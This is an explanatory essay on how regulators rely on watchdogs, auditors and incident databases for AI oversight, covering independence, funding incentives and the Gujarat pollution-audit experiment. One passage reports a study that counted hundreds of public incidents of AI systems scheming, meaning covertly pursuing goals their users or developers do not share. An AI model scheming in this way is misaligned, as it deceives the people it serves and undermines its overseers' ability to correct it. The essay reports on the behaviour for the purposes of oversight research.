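# When governments rely on civil society watchdogs for AI oversight: independence, funding and credibility

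## How outside evidence reaches the authorities that oversee AI

The public bodies that oversee artificial intelligence include data protection authorities, equality bodies, consumer regulators and, since 2023, specialised AI institutes. Much of the evidence they act on comes from watchdogs, which gather and report evidence about a company's conduct from outside both the company and government. Watchdogs include non-profits, academic groups, newsrooms and commercial AI testing firms.

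In Sweden, a journalistic investigation helped prompt a regulator to inspect a government agency's use of AI. The Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to score parents who claimed an allowance for staying at home with a sick child, and high scores led to fraud investigations. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports (2024), a non-profit newsroom, and the daily Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of more than 6,000 people whom the model had flagged in 2017. They found that it had over-selected women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a university education, and that innocent members of those groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025. In its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY explained that it had, among other things, read the Lighthouse article,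 which it attached as an annex.

The agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case in November because the processing IMY had meant to examine had ended, and made no finding on whether the model had been lawful. In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, an agency spokesperson said the agency had withdrawn the model because it wanted to check it against the EU's new AI regulation and now received absence data from employers. The earlier article helped to start the inspection, but it is harder to tell whether it also led the agency to stop using the model.

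### Six routes

Outside evidence reaches authorities by roughly six routes. The table gives the usual position on each; individual laws and contracts depart from it.

| Route | Who pays | Who chooses the subject | Who controls publication | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited report or complaint | The watchdog, often from donations | The watchdog | The watchdog | Donors can stop the money; the authority can close its case |
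| Commissioned or grant-funded study | The state | The state sets the field, and researchers may propose projects within it | Whoever the contract or grant terms name | The state |
| Accredited role | The accredited body | The law sets the field, and the body picks the cases | The accredited body, within reporting duties | The authority that granted the status |
| Audit required by law | Usually the audited company | The law | Often the company, under legal duties to publish | The company can change auditor; lawmakers can drop the duty |
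| Test inside a company | The company, the evaluator or a third party | Company and evaluator together | Both, under their agreement | The company, by withdrawing access |
| Press reports in a database | Newsrooms, then the database's sponsors | Editors, then the database's rules | Newsrooms, then the database's operator | Sponsors and data suppliers |

The Lighthouse article was an unsolicited report, and IMY chose to act on it. A formal complaint puts slightly more pressure on an authority. Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, even if they are not a victim. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to open a case. The July 2026 text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* keeps that wording.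 The EU's AI Office has a separate complaints channel for firms that build on other companies' general-purpose models. Those firms must explain why they qualify and give their names, because the European Commission does not accept anonymous complaints there.

In discrimination law, a watchdog's tests can serve as evidence that a company must rebut. Global Witness, a campaigning non-profit, ran experiments with job advertisements on Facebook in six countries and found, for example, that Facebook showed ads for mechanic jobs mostly to men and ads for preschool teaching jobs mostly to women. A Dutch and a French rights group used the results in four complaints. According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights agreed that this research established a presumption of indirect discrimination. Meta, which owns Facebook, then had to show that its algorithm did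 not discriminate, and the broadcaster KVIA reported that it failed to do so. France's Defender of Rights also found indirect discrimination in October 2025, but Meta rejected that ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Non-profit research, including AI Forensics' work on the chatbot Grok, has also figured in European enforcement against platforms.

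American complainants can often take a complaint to many authorities. Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies* describes a coalition's complaint about chatbots posing as therapists, addressed to the Federal Trade Commission and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state and the District of Columbia. That makes about a hundred offices, each of which could decide whether to pursue the complaint.

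Governments commission some of the outside evidence they receive. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs a Challenge Fund that offers academics and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000 per project. According to the official notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the fund is meant to close gaps in the institute's priority research areas, though applicants may propose other subjects.

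A government fund paid for *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. "Scheming" here means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers do not share. The researchers collected screenshots and shared chat links from X, had a language model score each post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and merged duplicate reports. They counted 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. The researchers acknowledge that wider use of AI agents or a change in what people post could account for the rise. The grant covered both the prototype monitoring system and the drafting of the report, which recommends that AI safety institutes, among others, invest in more monitoring of this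 kind.

Accreditation gives an organisation standing but not necessarily money. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, a national regulator can name an organisation a trusted flagger. Platforms must then prioritise its reports of illegal content. The Act provides no payment for the role. Trusted flaggers must publish a yearly account of their reports, and the regulator can revoke their status.

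The same Act requires the largest platforms to pay for their own yearly audits, and state audit laws in the US raise the same question of who should select and pay the auditor. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audits by the developer itself, audits by outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and audits by outsiders independent of the developer, such as public bodies, publicly appointed auditors and academics. It compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and finds that public bodies did more of the auditing where information was sensitive, where checking a firm's claims was expensive, and where the risks were uncertain or could fall on third parties. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only oversee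 the auditors. The paper does not measure which regime works better.

Some evidence exists only inside the company. A black-box test sends a model questions and records the answers, so anyone with ordinary access can run one. A white-box test examines the model's internals and needs the developer's consent or a legal order. Embedded evaluators have the most access, since they work inside an AI company with access like that of employees, but the company controls that access regardless of who pays them.

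### Incident databases built on the news

Press reports also reach officials in bulk, through databases of AI incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily pipeline:

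1. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. The monitor takes the events that involve AI.
2. A small OpenAI model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, hazards, where it plausibly could have, and unrelated events. The same procedure then runs on the individual articles.
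3. Another OpenAI model writes the title, summary, severity and other labels from three articles, which the system picks by the ranking of their outlets.
4. The system groups similar events, and it adds later articles for up to four days.

The OECD screens about 1,000 AI events each day and gives both 10 and 30 as the daily number it identifies as incidents or hazards. It does not verify the underlying reports.

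The other widely used collection, the AI Incident Database, relies on crowd-sourced news reports, which its editors merge into one entry per event. TIME reported that the number of incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but warned that growing media attention explains part of the rise.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count of incidents mixes together how much people use AI, how often a given amount of use does harm, and how likely a harm is to be reported. The count is roughly the product of the three, so a doubling could come from any of them. For an incident to be counted, someone must also notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and report it, and the report must then reach the database and fall within its scope. The biases at each stage multiply. A fatal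 crash of a self-driving car in the US passes through these stages easily, but a slow harm to someone who never learns that an algorithm was involved probably does not.

Their own trial shows how unstable the numbers can be. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two such harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 entries included individual cases, reports of safety tests and a few composite narratives, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its own users. A disclosure by one company can apparently change the yearly count by several orders of magnitude.

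The gaps in coverage have a pattern. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds that some themes lose coverage relative to others over time. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies and developers. In the 1,331 child-related incidents that *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines, no child gives an account directly; every account comes through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database included only a small fraction of their scheming incidents.

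Officials have few substitutes for outside evidence. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues could find AI-specific reporting duties only in the EU and California, with New York to follow in 2027. The California and New York laws cover only a handful of developers and the most serious events, and none of the three regimes requires the authorities to share the reports with the public.

### Why authorities turn to outsiders

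One reason governments rely on civil society watchdogs is staffing. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body may need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US, though they describe the figure as rough. Grants and contracts let a government use skills it does not have on staff.

Outsiders can also examine a body against its wishes. Lighthouse sent the Swedish agency dozens of information requests over three years and went to court twice. The agency refused nearly all the requests and would not even release figures it had already printed in its annual reports. Open-source methods avoid such refusals because, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues observe, collecting public posts requires neither investigatory powers nor a partnership with an AI company. A supplier's own evaluation is a poor replacement for hostile testing. A claim of 98% accuracy,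 for example, means little without an explanation of who suffers from the other 2%. *What do we need to better understand government use of AI?*, by the British charity mySociety, describes a roundtable whose participants warned of "evaluation washing", in which the language of evaluation lends a system legitimacy without answering the questions that matter.

Outside evidence can also emerge faster than company reports. The AI Act gives companies between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, whereas public posts can appear within minutes. Caseworkers may also see a problem early, although each sees only part of it. The mySociety roundtable heard of 20 domestic violence charities that had each reported a single instance of a new trend, which no single charity could have identified without the others' reports.

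Authorities can also turn to outsiders to build public trust. The UK government expected the Challenge Fund to strengthen public confidence as well as produce research. An authority with that aim benefits from both the outsider's reputation and its findings.

### Independence and four dependencies

A watchdog is independent when it can decide for itself what to study, how to study it, what to conclude and when to publish. It may have some of these freedoms without the others. For example, a grant-holder may be free to reach any conclusion about a subject the state has picked, while an evaluator with company access may reach a damning conclusion but have to wait for permission to publish it. Timing matters because a finding is much less useful after an agency has bought the system or a company has released it.

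Four dependencies can limit that freedom:

- **The state** supplies grants, contracts and official status, and can withdraw them.
- **The overseen company** may pay for the audit or the test, and may want the auditor back next year, or not.
- **Donors** keep most non-profits alive. mySociety's roundtable belonged to work that the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust supports.
- **Suppliers of data, computing power or model access** decide what a watchdog can examine at all.

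A safeguard against one kind of dependence may not protect against another. A watchdog that turns down government money still relies on donors, and a newsroom that shields its editors from donors still needs someone to release the data. In the Swedish case, the agency refused to hand over the dataset, but Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* recounts that a separate state inspectorate released the same data. The inspectorate had used it in 2018 to conclude that the model failed to treat applicants equally, a conclusion the agency rejected. Lighthouse could choose its own questions, but the data limited its analysis to records from 2017.

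The dependencies also overlap. The scheming study drew its posts from X, which shares an owner with Grok, one of the chatbots in the study's list of incidents. The OECD's monitor has all four dependencies: an intergovernmental body runs it, a foundation supports it, a news platform supplies the articles, and it uses OpenAI's models to identify incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. The monitor therefore relies on OpenAI's product to sort evidence about OpenAI, though this is not evidence that the models are biased in OpenAI's favor.

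A watchdog's actual independence depends on whether money, access or official favour changed any of its four choices, while its perceived independence depends on what other people believe about it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, shows why the two need separate evidence. Meta is the sole contributor to the trust that funds the board, and it chose many of the first members. One of those founding members maintains in *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (Just Security, 2026) that the funding has not compromised the board's independence, and mentions having publicly denounced Meta's retreat from content moderation. That may well be right, but a reader who knows only where the money comes from could still doubt it, and a member's own assurance is weak evidence either way.

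A trusted body can still quietly drop subjects that would upset a funder. Published rules help outsiders judge this to some extent. The Examination's *Policies*, from a non-profit newsroom, promise a firewall between revenue and coverage decisions, but readers cannot check whether it holds. Lighthouse put its code and data on GitHub, so sceptics can rerun the Swedish analysis to test its method and conclusion without trusting the newsroom. Rerunning it gives no information about stories that Lighthouse, or anyone else, decided not to pursue.

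## Theories of how watchdogs are co-opted, and why some favour a formal role

A watchdog may drop a subject or soften a finding without anyone telling it to. The best-known theory of how institutions co-opt their critics comes from the American sociologist Philip Selznick, who studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in the early 1940s. Congress had created this federal agency in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the South. The region was wary of the federal government, and private power companies wanted the TVA abolished. Its leaders adopted what they called a grass-roots policy of working through local institutions.

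In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Selznick argued that this policy also served as a defence. He used the term co-optation for the process by which an organisation takes outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence, and he distinguished two forms of it.

In formal co-optation, an organisation publicly appoints outsiders to committees, signs contracts with them or sets up new bodies for them, usually because it needs people to accept its authority or needs an orderly way to reach them. The Tennessee Valley Authority did this with county farmers' associations, which helped run its fertiliser demonstrations. The farmers took on work and a share of the responsibility, while officials kept most of the power to decide.

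In informal co-optation, an organisation gives real influence to outsiders strong enough to hurt it, and keeps this quiet because admitting it would damage its claim to serve everyone. The TVA left much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, whose advisers had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. In return, it gained allies who defended its electricity business. But the arrangement also changed the TVA. Its own agricultural staff came to oppose public ownership of land around the reservoirs, and they resisted other federal agencies, including one that served poor farmers.

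A small non-profit on a government's AI advisory panel is probably in the same position as the county farmers. An AI company on the same panel may be closer to the Farm Bureau, since it can withhold a model from government testers or take its investment elsewhere. Both are listed as members, so the membership list is a poor guide to who has influence.

Selznick studied a single agency, but there is some statistical support for his account of informal co-optation. In *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, Laurence O'Toole and Kenneth Meier analysed five years of performance data from 500 organisations and found that partners in an organisation's network can tilt its work towards its more advantaged clients. This finding concerns who gains from a network, so it is weaker evidence about whether critics inside one go quiet.

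### Legitimacy as a cost and as a bargaining chip

Some scholars think that participation itself co-opts watchdogs. Siapera and Farries (2025), in *Platform governance and civil society organisations*, examine European digital rights groups that work on the rules for online platforms. They recall the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations summit held in 2003 and 2005, whose organisers promised civil society full participation. In practice, civil society representatives often sat as observers and their contributions often ended up in annexes, but the organisers could still cite their presence as evidence of participation.

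Siapera and Farries also argue that to get a problem addressed, a group must put it in terms that states and companies already accept. The group may win a small change, but it also helps make the whole arrangement look democratic. They think this can happen even to groups that oppose the arrangement, because it results from a group's position between state and market rather than its opinions.

The claim is hard to test in that form because a group that wins a rule change and a group that officials ignore could both count as lending legitimacy. Siapera and Farries do acknowledge that groups sometimes disrupt the institutions they deal with. Selznick's version is easier to test, since a researcher can ask which decisions changed after the outsiders arrived and who benefited.

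The political scientist Markus Holdo draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same need for legitimacy. He argues that elites become powerful partly through their dealings with civil society groups that look weak, because those groups can give them legitimacy and with it more freedom to act. If so, a group can threaten to withhold that legitimacy. An AI authority that advertises its work with independent researchers would suffer some embarrassment if they walked out and explained why. But the threat only works if the public would notice and the group can afford to leave, which is hard for a watchdog that pays its staff from that authority's grants.

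### Tripartism: a seat with powers attached

The lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to have a much stronger formal role. In their article *Tripartism* (1991), they proposed giving such a group all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

Their argument starts from a game between a firm and a regulator, which they took from the political scientist John Scholz. The firm either complies with the law or evades it. The regulator either enforces flexibly, overlooking minor lapses and helping the firm improve, or applies the rules strictly. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the firm's rank first.

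| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm evades | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The argument then runs as follows.

1. If they play once, the firm does better by evading whatever the regulator does, and the regulator does better by being strict whatever the firm does. They end up at 2, 2, although both would prefer 3, 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma.
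2. If they meet again and again, the regulator can start out flexible, turn strict after an evasion and relax once the firm complies. A firm that cares enough about later rounds will comply, and both get 3.
3. That only works while the regulator wants to punish evasion. Long and friendly dealings make cooperation possible, but they also give the firm chances to change what the regulator wants. It can offer officials future jobs, political support or simply a quiet life. Once those favours outweigh the regulator's reasons to punish, the firm can evade and still meet a flexible regulator, which is its best outcome.
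4. Now add a public-interest group with the regulator's files and its power to prosecute. The group sees both the evasion and the regulator's inaction, and brings the case itself. Capturing the regulator no longer protects the firm, so the firm has much less reason to try. The group may seldom need to sue.

Access to the files matters as much as the right to sue, because without it a group would struggle to tell a sensible compromise with a compliant firm from a corrupt one with a firm that is evading the rules. The group would have to trust both or attack both, and attacks on compliant firms would destroy the cooperation that makes flexible enforcement worthwhile. Ayres and Braithwaite also thought that some leniency benefits everyone, for example where a rule is wasteful, and a group that has seen the files can let such leniency pass.

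One objection is that the firm will capture the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite answered that the position of guardian should be open to challenge. All members of the group, not just its leaders, would get the information, so they could spot and replace leaders who had become too lenient with the firm. Rival groups could also compete for the role.

An example with invented figures shows how the rivalry helps. Suppose a firm saves £10 million by evading the law and must spend £4 million on favours to keep the regulator silent. It gains £6 million by capturing the regulator. If it must also win over one group at the same price, it still gains £2 million. A second group raises the total cost to £12 million, and the firm is better off complying.

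The answer works well where several groups have the money and skill to use the files. That condition is hard to meet for advanced AI, because few outsiders can run the hardest tests. If a company or a government admits only one evaluator, there is no rival with the same information to expose it. Ayres and Braithwaite also saw the opposite danger, that a zealous group may prefer prosecution even when the firm has complied, and so push everyone back to the 2, 2 outcome.

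Tripartism and Selznick's theory are therefore compatible. A group that has a seat at the table but no access to the regulator's files and no right to act on its own is much like the TVA's county associations. The right to complain under the EU's AI Act falls well short of tripartism because the authority can decline to act.

### Intermediaries and how to pay them

Regulators also rely on outsiders other than public-interest groups. In *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017), Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal set out a more general model in which a regulator makes rules, a target must follow them, and an intermediary stands between the two. The intermediary may interpret the rules, monitor the target or certify that it complies. Regulators use intermediaries when they lack the skills, staff, independence or legitimacy themselves.

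Adding an intermediary between the regulator and the firm also creates new ways for oversight to fail. In the ordinary theory of capture, the firm influences the regulator directly. With an auditor as intermediary, the firm can instead influence the auditor, whose reports then mislead an honest regulator. An intermediary can also gain power over the regulator, which may no longer have the staff to check what it receives. Much depends on who picks the intermediary, because an auditor hired by the company it audits has different dependencies from one appointed by a ministry.

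Payment is the most studied part of this relationship. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a government that wants careful audits of AI companies but cannot tell a careful auditor from a cheap one. An auditor decides whether to invest in good tools and staff, and the company sees that choice before deciding how safely to behave. In the main case, a careful auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies and loses 1 unit of money on each audit before any government payment, while a cheap auditor catches none and breaks even. The government has 1.2 units to offer per audited company.

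Bova et al. show why it does not work to pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. A company that meets a careful auditor behaves safely, so the auditor finds nothing, collects no bounty, however large it is, and is left with its loss of 1. An auditor that does not invest in careful auditing at least breaks even. Auditors therefore stop investing, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

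Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back if the government later finds an unsafe company that the auditor missed. The table shows an auditor's earnings when companies adjust their behaviour to the audit.

| Payment rule | Careful auditor | Cheap auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment, reclaimed after a missed fault | −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 | 0 |

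Auditors now profit from being careful. Bova et al. also simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. Under the bounty, nearly all the auditors ended up doing cheap audits. With the reclaimable payment, many became careful, though not all, because auditors grew complacent once companies behaved well. Combining the two worked less well than the reclaimable payment alone. Where the risks were low, audits under the reclaimable payment slowed companies down for little benefit.

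The scheme works only if the government has another way to learn about faults that auditors miss. Bova et al. say it must monitor AI incidents, which in practice would mean relying partly on the journalists and databases that already supply much of the evidence. If nobody traces a harm to the system that caused it, an auditor that skimped on its checks keeps its money.

Auditors in the model also cannot accuse a safe company, but real auditors can, and both payment rules could tempt them to. A bounty rewards an accusation directly. Under the reclaimable payment, an auditor in doubt protects its fee by reporting a fault, unless it is also penalised for false alarms. The result applies best to commercial auditors, because the model's auditors care only about money, whereas a campaigning non-profit may look for faults whether or not anyone pays it.

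### Pressures that need no bribe

In these models, at least five ordinary features of a watchdog's work can have an effect similar to a bribe for a favourable report. Some of them lead to self-censorship, in which the watchdog softens or withholds a finding without being told to.

The first theory is that watchdogs are co-opted through contract renewal. By the time an auditor writes its report, its fee for that year is usually safe, but the client still decides whether to hire it again, so the client doesn't need to make threats. The pressure is the same whether the client is a ministry or an AI company. Researchers tested a remedy in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some reformers propose pooled funds, which collect money from all the overseen companies and pay auditors through a body that the companies do not control. But whoever runs such a fund still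 decides which auditors to hire again.

Fear of losing access can lead a watchdog to soften its reports even if it takes no money from the organisation it monitors. An evaluator may need a company's model, or a newsroom an agency's data, for years of future work, and one harsh report could end that access. The watchdog may even believe that a mild report now serves the public better in the long run. Sometimes that will be true, which makes it hard for outsiders to criticise the habit of softening reports.

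Watchdogs can also be co-opted more slowly, through shared staff and a shared outlook. In an essay for The Scholar & Feminist Online, the activist Paul Kivel argues that community leaders who take paid posts in government or non-profit programmes become beholden to their employers and drift away from the people they meant to serve. AI auditors may develop similar ties to companies. Bova et al. expect tests of the most advanced systems to require the kind of talent and experience found at the largest AI companies, so auditors will probably recruit from the firms they examine. A former employee may sincerely share the company's view of which risks matter. Conflict-of-interest rules would miss this because there is no payment to declare.

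Funders can also shape the evidence by choosing what gets studied. Suppose a government pays for ten studies of how criminals misuse chatbots and none of how its own welfare agency scores claimants. Each study may be honest and accurate, yet the evidence as a whole will favour the government. Private donors can do the same. Siapera and Farries cite earlier research on the information society summit, which found that donors' priorities and a shortage of funds could pull civil society groups away from the needs of the people they spoke for.

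Confidentiality, the last of the five, can prevent an evaluator from publishing a serious fault if it signed an agreement to see the company's system. The evaluator may also hesitate to repeat criticisms it made before signing, in case the company alleges a breach. Secrecy also undermines Ayres and Braithwaite's defence against a captured group, which depends on members and rivals seeing the same files as the leaders. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, for instance where a report would explain how to misuse a model, but it still weakens outside scrutiny.

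### How bias changes the meaning of a report

Bias also affects the people who read a watchdog's reports, as a worked example with hypothetical figures shows.

Suppose a regulator expects 30% of AI systems to be unsafe, and a watchdog's tests catch 80% of the unsafe ones and never raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 systems, 300 are unsafe, and the tests catch 240 of them. An honest watchdog therefore issues 240 adverse reports and 760 clean reports, of which 60 are wrong. After a clean report, the chance that the system is unsafe falls from 30% to 60/760, or about 8%.

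If the watchdog suppresses half of its adverse findings and issues clean reports instead, 120 more unsafe systems receive clean reports. The chance that a system with a clean report is unsafe rises from about 8% to about 20% (180/880), even though the remaining adverse reports are all still correct.

A watchdog that exaggerates, by contrast, makes its adverse reports less reliable. If it reports a fifth of its clean results as adverse, that adds 152 systems, of which 140 are safe and 12 are unsafe ones that the tests missed. The chance that a system with an adverse report is unsafe then falls from 100% to 252/392, or about 64%.

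| Watchdog's behaviour | Chance of an unsafe system after a clean report | After an adverse report |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 8% | 100% |
| Suppresses half of adverse findings | 20% | 100% |
| Reports a fifth of clean results as adverse | 8% | 64% |

Dependence on a funder can make a watchdog too lenient, which makes its clean reports less reliable, or lead it to exaggerate, which makes its adverse reports less reliable. If an AI company pays for a test, readers have reason to discount a clean result, but an adverse one deserves full weight because the evaluator had every reason to avoid it. If a watchdog's donors reward it for exposing scandals, its clean reports are more convincing than its adverse ones. Government money could push either way, depending on whether officials have bought the system or want to take its maker to court.

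Suspicion of bias reduces a watchdog's credibility even when the watchdog is honest. Suppose a regulator thinks a watchdog is equally likely to be honest or to suppress half of its adverse findings. After a clean report, the regulator should put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 15%. If the watchdog is in fact honest, the right figure is 8%. The watchdog can recover some of the lost credibility by giving readers a way to check its work.

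The example also assumes that a watchdog replaces a suppressed finding with a clean report. Often it would publish nothing instead. The 8% figure for clean reports would then still hold, and silence would be the warning sign, provided outsiders knew the test had taken place.

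## Experiments and statistics on who pays the watchdog

When a company pays its own auditor, readers usually have to guess how far to discount a clean report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that measured this among factory pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists hired a second team to repeat many of the auditors' readings.

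### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to file a yearly audit with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant picked an audit firm and paid it, much as bond issuers pay credit rating agencies. The auditors had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollutants, and send a report to the plant and the board.

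The court had recognized the conflict of interest and set limits. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Prices suggest that many audits were still partly fictitious. Among plants that reported a payment, the average was 24,000 rupees (about $480), while a full audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

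The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
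3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges re-measured a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine matter that leaves a boiler chimney, but the colleges found that 59% did. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors were writing down a safe number just under the limit instead of measuring.

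| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit was really over it | 34% | 8% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The last row is calculated from the published averages, assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. On that assumption, about a third of the clean results under the old system were false. The new system removed most of these false results, but auditors still reported far more readings just under the particulate limit than the colleges found.

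Some firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), so Duflo and colleagues could compare each of these firms with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants assigned to it by lot than at plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore did not come from better auditors volunteering for the new system. A narrower comparison, of each firm's readings with the matching re-checks, found a difference in the same direction but was less certain (p = 0.12).

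The effect on pollution itself was real but less consistent. About six months after the last audit visits, surveyors found pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants" without separating the two. The 0.21 estimate also depends heavily on extremely high readings at several plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, but the researchers had good reason to think the high readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

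The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Almost all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because only they faced much risk of a severe penalty. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up over 70% of the board's actions when it found a reading more than ten times the limit, but under 10% when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Between a quarter and just over a third of plants filed no audit in any given year, with no clear difference between the two systems.

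### What the bundle cannot separate

Plants under the new system received all the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them one at a time. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence on whether the source of the money matters, because plants simultaneously stopped paying their auditors and lost the power to choose or replace them.

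When auditors under the new system began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, the pollution levels they reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no such jump under the old system. The timing suggests that this part of the new system raised reported readings, but it was not randomised. The bonus cannot explain the whole difference, because auditors under the new system had reported higher readings from the start.

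The re-checks probably mattered as well. In the last season, the colleges began re-checking plants under the old system, and audit firms that had just been re-checked at one of these plants began to report more accurately at others like it. Duflo and colleagues infer that these auditors had realised someone might now catch them, though they call the evidence tentative.

Higher pay alone seems the weakest explanation. Auditors under the new system earned about 21,000 rupees more per plant than the old average, but the researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all. If nobody was checking, an auditor could have kept the raise or passed some of it back to the plant.

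The parts also depend on each other. If auditors are assigned to plants at random but nobody re-checks their readings, a plant can still offer a bribe. If readings are re-checked but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in work. And if the fee is too low to cover sampling, even an auditor with no reason to please the plant may invent the numbers. A regulator that copies only one part therefore cannot count on a proportional share of the benefit.

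The central pool held money that the researchers had raised for the study. The overseen plants did not pay into it, so the experiment did not test a pooled fund in the usual sense.

### What regulators kept

Gujarat later adopted part of the package, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment. The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012, but the audit scheme was based on a court order, and the court did not consent to the changes until 2015. Since then, software has matched auditors with plants, so neither the auditor nor an official chooses. The plants again pay for their audits, at a fixed price.

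The re-checks had still not begun in 2019. Officials read the audit reports themselves, and a former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable" and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, caused the delay. Gujarat had dropped, or at least postponed, the part of the scheme that could show whether the rest was working. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives a measure of how honest the audit reports have been since 2015.

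The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the Gujarat model but did not adopt it. India's national government then adopted random assignment in August 2025, when the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules. State pollution boards were severely short of inspectors by then, with 5,671 of their 11,562 approved posts vacant, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

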